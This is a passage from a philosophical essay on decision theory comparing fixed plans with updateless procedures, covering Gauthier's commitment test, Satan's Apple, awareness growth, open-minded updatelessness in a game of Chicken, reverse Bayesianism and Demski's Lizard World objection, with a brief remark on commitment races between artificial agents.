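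The social theorist Jon Elster would advise Ulysses to take another road, so that he can't enter the bar. The philosopher Scott Shapiro holds that a genuine decision itself removes the option. Verbeek objects that on Shapiro's account nobody could break a genuine decision, so deciding would always prevent weakness of will. Verbeek, following Bratman, holds that Ulysses can still enter the bar, but that his plan makes doing so irrational unless he learns something new.

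The plan has this authority because Ulysses has reasons to settle the matter early that are unrelated to the merits of beer. He trusts his judgement more now than he will at the door. Verbeek thinks an agent without such reasons should leave the question open. Mark, who is eleven, finds girls repulsive and has noticed that older boys don't. He shouldn't resolve to avoid girls for life, because he has no reason to think he will judge worse at sixteen.

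Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* gives a general account of agents who keep to their plans. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what she will prefer later and adopts only plans that she expects to carry out given those preferences. A "resolute" chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and follows it even where she would have chosen differently without a plan. For example, a sophisticated chooser who expects to give in to a drink if she passes a bar takes a longer road to avoid it, while a resolute chooser plans not to stop and walks past. McClennen's case for resoluteness rests largely on avoiding such precautions, since they take time or effort and keeping a resolution may not.

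### Gauthier's condition

A resolute agent still needs to know which plans she should stick to. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, proposes a test and introduces it with a case adapted from David Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. The first needs help next week, and the second will give it only if he expects help in return. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, where he will never see his neighbours again. He doesn't care about the second farmer, and he is a poor liar.

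Suppose a farmer's harvest is worth 5 to him if he works alone and 10 if he has help, and a farmer who helps someone else loses 3. Once the first farmer has received help, he ends up with 10 if he leaves and 7 if he stays to return it, so he will leave if he decides by comparing the two. His neighbour can see this and doesn't help, so the first farmer gets only 5.

Gauthier thinks the farmer should instead ask whether keeping his word leaves him better off than if he had never given it. It does, because 7 is more than 5, so he can sincerely offer his help and then has sufficient reason to provide it. When the time comes, he should choose only among actions that are "intentionally compatible" with his earlier ones. An action is compatible if he could have done everything he has already done while consciously intending it. Someone can buy a ticket to Boston while intending to stay home, so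 staying home is compatible with having bought it. But nobody can sincerely promise help while intending to withhold it, so leaving for Florida is incompatible with the farmer's promise.

An objector might say that the farmer would do well to make himself irrational, by convincing himself that he ought to return the help, but that returning it would still be irrational. Gauthier replies that this treats actions too much like beliefs. A belief is judged by whether it is true, whatever methods people use to find the truth, but he sees no similar standard for single actions. He instead judges a way of deliberating by whether it makes one's life go well, including through the opportunities it opens up. This puts him fairly close to Colin, who also judges his choices by the advantages of being someone who makes them. But Gauthier's farmer is committed only because he actually gave an assurance.

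Gauthier applies the test to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar who is very good at detecting intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin in the morning that will make you ill for a day. He pays whether or not you later drink it. Kavka thinks it couldn't be rational to drink once the money is in the bank. Gauthier thinks you should drink. He points out that you would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timed device ready to pour the toxin into your mouth, if that were the only way to convince the scholar. Making up your mind to drink gets you the same money without the bad night.

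The comparison with the couch shows that the money is worth the illness, but not that someone with free hands has a reason to drink in the morning. Bratman rejects Gauthier's solution. In a later paper, he discusses theories on which we judge habits of keeping to plans by their results, and particular choices by whether they fit those habits. He defends only a restricted theory of this kind for people, but conjectures that an unrestricted one may suit designers of artificial planners better.

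Gauthier's test gives a different result for threats than for assurances. Suppose Ruth tells a neighbour that she will sue unless he moves his fence, and that suing would cost her $5,000 and gain her nothing. She may expect the threat to work, but if he ignores it and she sues, she will be $5,000 worse off than if she had never threatened him. She knows this beforehand, so she can't rationally commit herself to suing. Someone who keeps an assurance has usually already received what she wanted in exchange, but someone who carries out a threat has not, because the threat has failed.

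The next table applies the test to these cases and to three from the earlier discussion.

| Commitment | Result of carrying it out | Result of never having made it | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the neighbour's help | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| Pay the desert driver | Alive, and $1,000 poorer | Dead in the desert | Yes |
| Drink the toxin | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | Neither | Yes |
| Sue over the fence | $5,000 poorer | No loss | No |
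| Pay Omega after heads | $10 poorer | No loss | No |
| Take the box with the bomb in it | Death by burning | Hours of cleaning | No |

Many people will find these verdicts more comfortable than Colin's. The agent pays the driver who saved her life, but she doesn't burn to death for the sake of a policy. The test's verdicts are less comfortable when an agent needs to resist threats. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes two people who share a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. One hopes to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other makes himself disposed to ignore threats, which is his only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that ignoring this threat and dying would be rational, but he later revised his view. Under the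 1994 test, the victim should hand over the coconut, assuming that death is worse than slavery. If he would do that, anyone who can read his dispositions will know that he yields to serious threats.

Ruth's refusal to pay blackmailers has the same weakness. If someone threatens her anyway and exposure would hurt her by more than $100, keeping her resolution leaves her worse off than if she had made no resolution and paid. She could reply that she is adopting a policy for many occasions, and that the benefit of deterring other threats will outweigh the harm of one exposure. Gauthier himself turns to policies in some of the harder cases.

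### Why an actual plan matters

McClennen and Gauthier require the agent to have planned or committed herself beforehand, but Meacham's rule doesn't. This difference matters in Nesov's version of the counterfactual mugging, in which the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed heads. Meacham's rule requires her to pay. A resolute chooser has no earlier plan to follow, so she decides afresh and keeps her $10. If she had heard about the game before the toss, she could have adopted the plan worth $45 and then paid, although Gauthier's test would still release her from it.

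An agent can therefore miss out because she learned of an opportunity too late. But unlike Colin, she never has to reconstruct an imaginary commitment. Ruth made her resolution at a particular time, with certain beliefs and in specific words.

### Satan's Apple and the ability to bind oneself

A third group of philosophers thinks that standard decision theory is enough, without resoluteness or a new decision rule. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne take this view and add that an agent who can bind herself should do so when it helps. Their main example is Satan's Apple, in which Eve decides whether to take each of infinitely many slices of an apple.

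They first consider an Eve who chooses all her slices at once. Each slice makes her better off whatever else she takes, but it doesn't follow that she should take them all. If there are finitely many options, an agent who picks the better alternative on each separate point ends up with the best combination, whereas with infinitely many there may be no best combination. Eve can only choose a combination that is good enough, which is easy. If each slice is half the size of the one before, the first *n* slices make up 1 − 1/2ⁿ of the apple, so ten slices give her more than 99.9% of it.

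When Satan offers the slices one at a time and Eve can't bind herself, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every slice, as long as she is sure her present choice doesn't influence later ones. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one slice. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he does best for Eve by recommending that she take slice 37, and every other adviser reasons the same way.

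They deny that a revisable plan would help. Eve might resolve to stop after a million slices, but when she reaches the next one she can still change her mind, and taking it is still worth slightly more than refusing. They disagree with McClennen, whose resolute chooser would stop because she had planned to. But they count it as binding if someone can form a plan and cause herself to follow it unreflectively, which narrows the disagreement. Bratman's planner, who normally doesn't reopen a settled question, may be able to do something close to that.

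However, Eve's binding would have to be extraordinarily strong. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that even a tiny independent chance of lapsing at each slice would ruin her. If that chance is one in ten million, then over infinitely many slices she will, with probability 1, take infinitely many. This problem is peculiar to infinite cases. Over a thousand slices, her chance of lapsing at all would be only about one in ten thousand.

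Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, and he supports this by comparing binding with omniscience. Omniscience would be useful too, but we don't overlook a theory's bad results for agents who lack it. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds that agents in Eve's position are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the trader poorer. Philosophers usually treat this vulnerability as a sign of defective preferences, but Eve's preferences have no obvious defect.

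Meacham's objection seems right as a criticism of a theory of rational choice, but it matters less to someone deciding how to live, because she may be able to change which problem she faces. One of Meacham's own examples, adapted from Reed Richter, shows how a definite plan can help. A man stands in the desert between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, five hours before nightfall. Death is waiting in whichever city a reliable predictor expected him to choose. Each step towards Aleppo makes the man more confident that Death is there, so if he follows causal decision theory he turns round, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He wanders for four hours, then hurries to the nearer city because jackals will eat anyone still outside at nightfall. If he could bind himself to walk to Aleppo, he would be no safer from Death, but he would spend those four hours resting in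 a tavern.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers face a similar choice about whether to settle the content of a commitment early or late. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules versus Standards* analyses the economics of this choice. A rule might forbid driving faster than 55 miles an hour, while a standard might forbid driving at an excessive speed. Kaplow distinguishes them by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers who write a rule do most of this work before anyone acts, while those who write a standard leave it to drivers, who must guess how a court would decide, and to the courts.

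Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less work to apply. A rule is therefore better when similar cases come up often, because lawmakers do the work once and everybody uses it. When cases are rare and varied, much of the work of writing detailed rules would go into situations that never arise.

The same reasoning applies to Ruth and Colin. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that drafting a list costs 100 units of effort and consulting it costs 1 unit per case, while a procedure costs nothing to adopt and 10 units each time someone applies it. After *n* cases the list has cost 100 + *n* and the procedure 10*n*. The list is cheaper when

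100 + *n* < 10*n*, which means that *n* > 100/9 ≈ 11.1.

After eleven cases, the list has taken 111 units of effort and the procedure 110. After twelve, the totals are 112 and 120, so the list takes less total effort from the twelfth case on. Someone who expects to face a problem only two or three times should not draft a list for it.

Colin can narrow the gap by remembering his answers. If he works out once what to do about restaurants, he can reuse the answer at the next one, much as courts turn a standard into something like a rule by following precedent. He builds a list as he goes, so he doesn't draft entries he never uses. But he still has to work out what to do in each new kind of case when it arises, and he may be tired, hurried or frightened at the time.

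The calculation also assumes that both methods give equally good answers. Suppose instead that the list, being cruder, leads to mistakes that lose an average of *e* units per case. The list is then better overall only when *n* > 100/(9 − *e*). If *e* is 4, the list becomes better at the twenty-first case, and if *e* is 9 or more, it never does.

Supporters of definite plans must concede that such mistakes will happen, because a list has no entry, or the wrong one, for cases its author did not consider. Ruth's list had no entry for the desert driver. Her entry on blackmail gives the wrong answer if the police ask her to pay with marked notes so that they can arrest the blackmailer. Bratman's override would let her reconsider in such a case, and Gauthier also allows people to change their minds when a situation differs significantly from what they reasonably expected. But she still needs a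 way to decide what to do once she reconsiders. If she chooses whatever looks best given her current beliefs, she will pay the blackmailer and help the police, but she will also keep the driver's $1,000, and a driver who can foresee that will leave her in the desert.

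## Cases nobody foresaw

Suppose Ruth and Colin each receive an email demanding $100. It comes from a computer program that has emailed a million people and will publish something embarrassing about everyone who doesn't pay. Both normally refuse blackmailers, and Colin does so because refusing discourages threats. But this program threatens everybody without predicting how anyone will respond, so a policy of refusing doesn't prevent the threat. Neither of them had ever thought of a blackmailer like this.

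Colin never thought of such programs, so he gave them no probability. He would be better off if he had thought of them and considered them rare. He would then have given them a small probability, and his policy would already allow for them, though perhaps badly if that probability was wrong.

Awareness growth happens when someone thinks of a possibility to which she had given no probability because it had never occurred to her. The standard Bayesian rule for learning, conditionalisation, doesn't cover this. Under that rule, someone who learns that it rained last night adopts the probabilities she previously had on the supposition of rain, which she can't do if she had never thought of rain. Treating the missing possibility as if it had probability zero doesn't help, because conditionalisation never raises a zero. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded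 Bayesianism* (2021) that a standard Bayesian who first hears of a hypothesis during an inquiry will give it probability zero forever.

An agent can prepare for surprises by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. If Colin had reserved 5% for it, he might have been slower to settle on refusing. But a catch-all has almost no content, so he can't use it to work out whether the unknown thing would favour paying or refusing. When he does think of automated blackmail, he still has to decide how much of the 5% to give it.

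### Closed and open minds

The wording of Ruth's resolution covers the email, so she refuses at once, although she never considered whether refusing makes sense against a program. For cases her list doesn't cover, like the desert, she could add a default, such as "if nothing here applies, wait a day and ask my sister". That would fill every gap, but it prescribes the same response to every surprise. Waiting a day may be reasonable for someone with a strange email, but it is dangerous for someone dying of thirst.

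To evaluate a policy of refusing, Colin needs a prior probability that he will face a program, and he doesn't have one. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) describe two ways he could respond in *Open-minded updatelessness*. A closed-mindedly updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to her current plan. An open-mindedly updateless agent revises her prior to include the possibility, then follows the policy she now thinks she should have committed to at the outset.

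If Colin is closed-minded, he is hardly better off than Ruth, because he applies an answer that doesn't take the program into account. His plan may not even give him an answer. For example, someone playing a board game might discover a rule that forbids the move she had planned. Macé and colleagues suggest that a closed-minded agent could be open-minded in such cases, or follow the possible plan most similar to the one she intended. So a procedure is better than a list in unforeseen cases only if the agent can extend her prior to them.

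An agent has open-minded priors if, whenever she becomes aware of new possibilities, she adopts the prior she now thinks she should have had at the start over everything she can now conceive of. Colin, for example, asks how likely he should have thought automated blackmail was before any threat arrived, rather than how likely it is that a program sent the email in front of him. He uses the new idea without updating on the email, so he is still updateless. Meacham's rule could take the same form if its initial credences are those an agent should have with no evidence but with all her present concepts.

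Macé and colleagues leave open what makes a prior the one an agent "should have had". They favour giving her principles for assigning probabilities to any collection of possibilities, which she can reapply each time the collection grows. They also allow that she might later improve the principles.

The concern is about artificial agents in a commitment race, where each side gains by committing before the other. An early artificial general intelligence might commit itself before it had thought of everything that mattered, such as what another party regards as a fair bargain. If its version of updatelessness were closed-minded, it could not revise the commitment when it later thought of what it had missed.

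### An unexpected opponent in Chicken

Macé and colleagues work through the problem in a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first, and she sees his move before making hers. The predictor forecasts perfectly how Alice would respond to each move he could make, then chooses the one that is best for him. Alice gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare and they crash.

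Alice will dare if her opponent swerves, so she only has to decide what to do if he dares. If she would swerve, he foresees this and dares, and she gets −1. If she would dare, he foresees a crash and swerves to avoid it, and she gets 0. She therefore does best to commit to daring whatever he does.

Now add a "crazy" predictor, who dares no matter what Alice's policy is. The label covers more than madmen. It includes a predictor who dares by mistake, and one who wrongly forecasts that she will swerve. If *p* is Alice's prior probability that her opponent is crazy, her two policies have these expected values:

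Dare whatever happens: (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*

Swerve if he dares: (1 − *p*) × (−1) + *p* × (−1) = −1

Swerving is better when −1 > −10*p*, which means that *p* > 1/10.

Suppose, though, that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to daring whatever happens and expects to see her opponent swerve. He dares. By her prior this was impossible, and it makes her think of the crazy type for the first time. (She might have thought of something else, such as that her eyes were deceiving her, but the example assumes that she doesn't.)

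A closed-minded Alice dares anyway, as she planned. An open-minded Alice has to decide what probability she should have given to crazy predictors before the game. She might give each type of predictor a probability of 1/2 by the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any possibility. Daring is then worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. Macé and colleagues call the equal split unrealistic and suggest that she could instead consider what sort of evolution might have shaped her opponents.

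An updateful agent would also swerve, but for a different reason. Once he has dared, she swerves because −1 is better than the −10 she would get from a crash, however unlikely she previously thought crazy predictors were. The next table gives the value of each approach under Alice's revised prior, first for *p* = 1/2 and then for *p* = 1/20.

| How Alice responds when he dares | If *p* = 1/2 | If *p* = 1/20 |
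|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded: keeps to her original plan | Dares, worth −5 | Dares, worth −0.5 |
| Open-minded: follows the best policy by her revised prior | Swerves, worth −1 | Dares, worth −0.5 |
| Updateful: takes the best act now that he has dared | Swerves, worth −1 | Swerves, worth −1 |

The open-minded Alice can be surprised and still drive on. She does so if *p* is 1/20, even though she can now infer that the man in front of her is crazy and that they are about to crash, since a normal predictor would have foreseen her choice and swerved. Her reason is the same as the agent's reason for taking the left-hand box in Bomb, and many people will find it just as hard to accept.

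### Exploiting an open mind

A normal predictor who knows about crazy types can take advantage of Alice. If her revised prior will be 1/2, he foresees that daring will make her think of crazy predictors and then swerve. So he dares, and she gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have got 0. Similarly, if Colin decides to pay automated blackmailers, an ordinary blackmailer who learns of this can write an email that looks as if a program sent it.

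Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if two conditions hold for some priors and some type of adversary. The adversary's best policy increases her awareness, and the policy she then considers best does worse against him than the one she considered best before. Both policies are judged from her new, more aware point of view. Judged this way, Alice would get 0 from a normal predictor by daring and gets −1 by swerving.

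She would like her policy to be both unexploitable and optimal by her revised prior, but in this game it can't be both. If *p* is above 1/10, the only optimal policy is to swerve when he dares, and the only unexploitable one is to dare whatever happens. This example shows that no rule can guarantee both properties, though it doesn't show how often they conflict. They conflict when a discovery changes the agent's mind in a way that helps whoever caused the discovery, and the change is bad for her in the cases where he causes it but good on average over all the cases she might have faced.

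Alice could follow either of two rules, one for each property. Under *ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness*, each time her awareness grows she adopts an open-minded prior and starts to follow the best policy by that prior that is consistent with what she has already done. If she has thrown her steering wheel out of the window, she can no longer swerve, whatever occurs to her afterwards. Under *unexploitable open-minded updatelessness*, she does the same unless revising her policy would make her exploitable, in which case she keeps to a policy that was acceptable before her awareness grew.

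Macé and colleagues prefer the first rule because they think the second gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. When *p* is 1/2, swerving leaves Alice 1 point worse off against a normal predictor and 9 points better off against a crazy one, for an average gain of 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 1 = 4. Following the second rule would mean choosing a policy she considers four points worse, just to prevent one kind of opponent from profiting.

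This argument is good as long as Alice's revised prior is sensible. Suppose only one predictor in a thousand is really crazy, but she gives the crazy type a probability of 1/2 whenever she thinks of it. Normal predictors will all dare, and she will lose 1 in every game. If she had stayed closed-minded, she would have lost 10 once in a thousand games, an average of 0.01. So if she overrates new ideas, she can lose a hundred times as much by being open-minded.

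An agent who follows the first rule might also foresee trouble and want to make herself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think she would have reason to do so only if at least one of three conditions holds. Being open-minded might take more computation. She might expect to end up with beliefs or preferences she doesn't currently endorse, for example because she spends time with persuasive people. Or others might treat her differently, perhaps because they find a fixed plan easier to simulate and so take it more seriously as a commitment. They don't work out when these conditions hold. That would require a model of what an agent believes about her own future beliefs, which is hard to construct for ideas she hasn't had yet. Colin may suspect he will think of new kinds of blackmailer, but he can't list them and check whether each would make him better or worse off.

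### Finding the prior one should have had

Alice swerves if she gives crazy predictors a probability of 1/2 and drives on if she gives them 1/20, so her choice depends on how she extends her prior. The best-known proposal is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced in 2013. When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, she should keep her old probabilities in the same proportions to one another:

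P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

P is her probability function before her awareness grows, P⁺ is her function afterwards, and A and B are possibilities she was already aware of. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates the rule with the weather. You think there is a 0.4 chance that tomorrow will be cold and rainy and a 0.1 chance of cold and snowy. Then you realise that it might be misty instead. If you give mist a probability of, say, 0.2, the other two fall to 0.32 and 0.08, and cold rain is still four times as likely as cold snow.

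The rule seems reasonable, but it doesn't determine how much probability to give mist. For this reason, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) add a further assumption about acts in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*. The original rule doesn't help Alice. She was certain that her opponent was normal, so she has no proportions among types of opponent to preserve, and the rule permits a probability of either 1/2 or 1/20.

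Reverse Bayesianism also fails in cases where it does give advice. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which hadn't occurred to him. He now thinks an affair is less likely, relative to the two just being warm friends, than he did before. This changes a ratio that reverse Bayesianism requires him to keep, but he isn't being irrational.

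In that example, the new possibility is an alternative to the ones he had considered. Steele and Stefánsson also give an example in which the new possibility divides the old ones more finely. You are wondering whether the film at your local cinema is a thriller or a comedy, and whether it is in French or German. Then you realise that the language might be easy or difficult. The owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language. You associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller. Again the proportions change, because the new idea is evidence about the old question.

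Mahtani's two counterexamples suggest that no small repair will save the rule. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You give the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Until now, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had the same probability. If their ratio can't change, they must still be equally probable, which gives the other tenant a probability of zero. The natural response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and let the probability that a tenant is singing rise.

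In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin that you think has a lion on the tails side. You then realise that some of these coins have Stonehenge there instead. This time the natural response is to keep heads and tails at 0.5 each and take the probability for Stonehenge entirely from the lion. The table gives one reasonable set of numbers for each case.

| Case | Before | After | Proportion that stays the same |
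|---|---|---|---|
| Singing in the shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | Landlord to Bob |
| Tossing a coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 | Heads to tails |

The two cases have the same logical form and the same initial probabilities, but they call for different answers, so a rule based only on the form and those probabilities can't get both right. Colin has to make a similar decision about automated blackmailers. He could count them among the blackmailers he already expected, which lowers the chance of meeting an ordinary one, or as an additional danger, which hardly changes that chance. A policy of refusing is worth more to him if they are an additional danger, because it works by deterring ordinary blackmailers.

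Defenders of reverse Bayesianism can reply that these cases involve two steps. First your awareness grows and the proportions stay the same, and then you learn something that changes them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) takes a related approach, generalising reverse Bayesianism by combining awareness growth with conventional updating. Steele and Stefánsson reject the two-step reading of their own examples as artificial, because nothing seems to prompt the second step. The man with the suspicious partner gets no new evidence between thinking of the party and doubting the affair. In *Awareness revision and belief extension* (2024), Roussos answers Mahtani by dividing the process differently. He thinks an agent must settle how the new possibility fits among the old ones before asking how to extend her probabilities to it. This fits the singer and the coin well, since you have to know that Stonehenge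 is a kind of tails before you can decide which probability to reduce. Colin would still have to settle how automated blackmail fits among the possibilities he already knew.

Mahtani suspects that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. Suppose you are visiting a flat and learn that another tenant lives there. You will be mildly surprised if this is your first visit and the place looks like shared accommodation, but astonished if you have often stayed there and the flat is small and cosy. The possibility hadn't occurred to you in either case, so something else must explain the difference. She proposes that you were already disposed to find it more believable in the first case than in the second.

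If Mahtani is right, Alice can partly discover the prior she should have had by asking how surprised she would have been to meet a crazy predictor. This would work best for possibilities made from familiar parts, such as another tenant or a reckless driver. Mahtani doesn't try to extend her account to radically new concepts, and an agent who meets one may have no earlier disposition to draw on.

### New ideas that fit the past too well

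Even an agent who assigns each new idea a modest prior can go wrong if the ideas keep coming. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove this for agents who use competing hypotheses to predict a series of outcomes, each either 0 or 1. If a standard Bayesian's initial hypotheses include the true one, and she gives it positive probability, her predictions will converge on the true probabilities with probability 1. They ask whether the same holds, once someone proposes the true hypothesis, for an open-minded Bayesian, who adds hypotheses as other people propose them.

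An agent who already has the true hypothesis will still come to predict well if the number of new hypotheses is finite. If new ones keep arriving forever, false ones can keep her predictions away from the truth. Suppose the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin and she already has the hypothesis that the coin is fair. After twenty tosses, someone proposes a hypothesis tailored to the results so far, on which exactly those twenty results were certain and the next toss has an 80% chance of heads. Under the fair-coin hypothesis, that exact sequence had a probability of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Even if she gives the new hypothesis a prior of only 1/1,000 and the fair-coin hypothesis the rest, she ends up favouring the new one by about a thousand to one, and she expects heads next. Later tosses will discredit it, but by then someone may have proposed another hypothesis tailored to the results.

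Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is for the agent to treat a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the earlier results exactly as well as she did, so its probability when it arrives is the prior she assigns it. She also takes the priors of all new hypotheses from a limited reserve of probability. With both restrictions, her predictions of the next outcome again converge on the true probabilities once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that the result extends to predictions about the whole future but have not proved it.

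These theorems are about prediction, and Alice is choosing a policy, but the same temptation is present in her game. She thinks of crazy predictors because an opponent who dares no matter what she does would perfectly explain what she has just seen. An open-minded prior is not supposed to depend on how well that explanation fits, but Alice may find it hard to ignore what she saw when she tries to work out what she should have believed earlier.

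A limited reserve would also affect how Alice plays. If she never gave all the new types of predictor together a probability above 1/10, daring would never be worth less than −1, so no new crazy type could make her swerve. Normal predictors couldn't exploit her in this way, but she would crash into every crazy one, just as if she were closed-minded. When she chooses the size of the reserve, she is deciding how far new ideas can change her policy before she knows what those ideas are.

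### Ideas that an opponent supplies

In the comments on the post by Macé and colleagues, which quotes his own post on commitment races, Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that open-mindedness solves the problem. Even if everyone is open-mindedly updateless, each agent can behave in a way the others never imagined, leading them to revise their priors to include agents who behave that way. They may then conclude that they should have adopted a policy of giving in. Agents would therefore race to commit to strange and threatening strategies, much as they would if they were updateful.

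One of the authors replied that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy predictors from the beginning. She would have wanted to swerve then too, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of it. If revising a prior means adopting the one she should have had, others have an incentive only to make her aware of things she would have wanted to know about anyway. Kokotajlo wasn't persuaded, and compared her to someone who gives in to ordinary threats and wishes she had never been born.

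The reply works if Alice becomes aware of everything relevant, but an opponent can choose what to bring to her attention. Suppose her revised prior gives crazy predictors 12% and normal ones 88%. Daring is worth −1.2 and swerving −1, so she swerves. She hasn't thought of bluffers, who always dare at first but pull over at the last moment if she drives on. If she also considered bluffers and gave them 20%, keeping the ratio of the other two types the same, crazy predictors would fall to 9.6%. Against a bluffer she gets 0 by daring and −1 by swerving, so daring would be worth −0.96 overall, and she would dare. A normal predictor therefore profits by making her think of crazy predictors but not bluffers, whereas she would have been better off knowing about both or neither.

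Alice can protect herself to some extent by asking why she has had the new idea. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a similar problem in contracts, where one party may make another aware of possible costs she hadn't considered. The first party may do this strategically, so beliefs that simply follow the new awareness may not fit that party's incentives. The paper therefore applies reverse Bayesianism only to the types that the newly aware party can't rule out. Alice can't rule out either of the types she originally considered in this way, because a crazy predictor always dares and a normal one dares if he expects her to swerve. But Colin could reasonably ask who would benefit if he believed that a program had sent his email.

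A new idea may also change what Alice thinks of the other person. Halpern and Piermont (2020) show in *Dynamic Awareness* that someone who becomes aware of a further possibility can reasonably conclude, from that alone, that another agent isn't rational. If Alice drew that conclusion, she would change her view of how likely her opponent is to respond to incentives at all, and her whole policy depends on that likelihood.

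Kokotajlo's other objection concerns what agents learn by reasoning. To reconstruct a prior, Colin has to remove everything he learned from observation and keep everything he worked out by thinking. Kokotajlo questioned whether the two are so distinct. He also argued that the problem recurs even if they are, because agents aren't logically omniscient. They think of new hypotheses and improve their priors gradually, so an agent who ignores every observation may still have to choose between committing now and thinking longer.

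One author thought the difficulty was about logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Suppose Omega's game depends on whether some mathematical statement is true instead of on a coin, and Colin first thinks of the statement at the same moment he proves it. Under his rule, he has to ask what probability he should have given the statement before he had the proof, and nobody has an agreed method for assigning such probabilities. The author accepted this but considered it a problem for every decision theory that relies on priors over logical statements, not for open-mindedness in particular.

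That is a fair defence of an open-minded prior against a closed-minded one. It doesn't help Colin choose between a procedure and a list, because Ruth can apply "never give money to strangers who set me puzzles" without any prior over mathematics. Kokotajlo did think the proposal plausibly improves matters somewhat, since an agent who disregards observations is at least harder to influence by what others do in front of her.

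## Deciding by the beliefs one started with

Macé and colleagues let an agent revise her prior when she thinks of something new. But Colin might have thought of every possibility that matters and still have assigned foolish probabilities to some of them. If he is updateless, he keeps choosing by those probabilities no matter how much evidence he collects against them. So even if he could work out exactly what his rule requires, he should ask whether he wants to follow it.

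Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) raises the problem with a repeated version of the counterfactual mugging, using Nesov's stakes of $100 and $10,000. The coin falls against you, and you pay the $100. A week later Omega asks for another $100, based on the same toss. In the third week you ask how long this will go on, and Omega says forever. If the coin had fallen the other way, Omega would have brought you $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that you would have paid.

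Paying is worth $4,950 every week under the prior, just as in the one-off game, so if the first payment is right, the thousandth is too. After two years the agent has paid $10,400 for the sake of a world she knows did not occur. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then, and more so if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin, because in that case the alternative was never possible.

Some readers of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* said they would keep paying. One compared the case to a mugging in which Omega visits once and asks for a recurring payment. The comparison seems right, because the agent learns nothing about the coin after the first week that could justify stopping later. Demski came to agree that the story persuades only people who already share his intuition, and he now relies more on a second example.

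### Lizard World

People who say that UDT pays Omega assume that the agent's prior matches the story, with even odds for the coin and nothing else that matters. But no real agent starts life expecting to meet Omega. She first gathers evidence that Omega exists and keeps its word, and then gets the offer. If she is updateless, she can use this evidence to recognise her situation, but she still evaluates her policies by what she believed before she had it.

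Suppose her prior gave a 50% chance to Earth and a 50% chance to Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they reward anyone whose policy is updateful, including the part of it that covers what she would do on Earth. She in fact lives on Earth, and everything she sees confirms it. Omega tosses a coin, it falls against her, and he asks for $100. If the lizards' reward is worth *R* dollars, her policies have these values:

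Pay on Earth: 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475

Refuse on Earth: 0.5 × *R*

She refuses if *R* is more than $4,950, although there are no lizards to reward her. An updateful agent would refuse too, but lizards with other preferences could lead her to do things no updateful agent would consider, such as hopping everywhere on Earth if they rewarded people for it.

Nobody would give the lizards a probability of 50%. If their probability is *q*, she refuses when *qR* > (1 − *q*) × $4,950. At one in a million, she refuses only if the reward *R* is worth more than about $4.95 billion. A low probability therefore protects her only if the possible rewards aren't enormous.

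She can't leave such worlds out, because she can never learn that she is in a world to which her prior gives no probability. An agent who doesn't know what kind of world she will be in has to spread her probability over a huge range of worlds. The best-known prior of this kind, Solomonoff's, gives some probability to every world that a computer program could generate, and more to those with shorter programs. Each extra binary digit roughly halves the probability, so a world whose program is twenty digits longer than Earth's gets about a millionth as much. Many strange worlds will have programs no longer than that. The lizards' program needn't describe Earth if they reward updateful behaviour wherever it occurs.

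One reader replied that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem. Someone convinced that God rewards people after death for never eating apples will avoid apples all her life. Demski thinks an updateless agent is worse off, because an ordinary Bayesian can lower the probability of such a god as evidence comes in, and other people can correct her expectations, whereas an updateless agent keeps giving the lizards the probability it started with.

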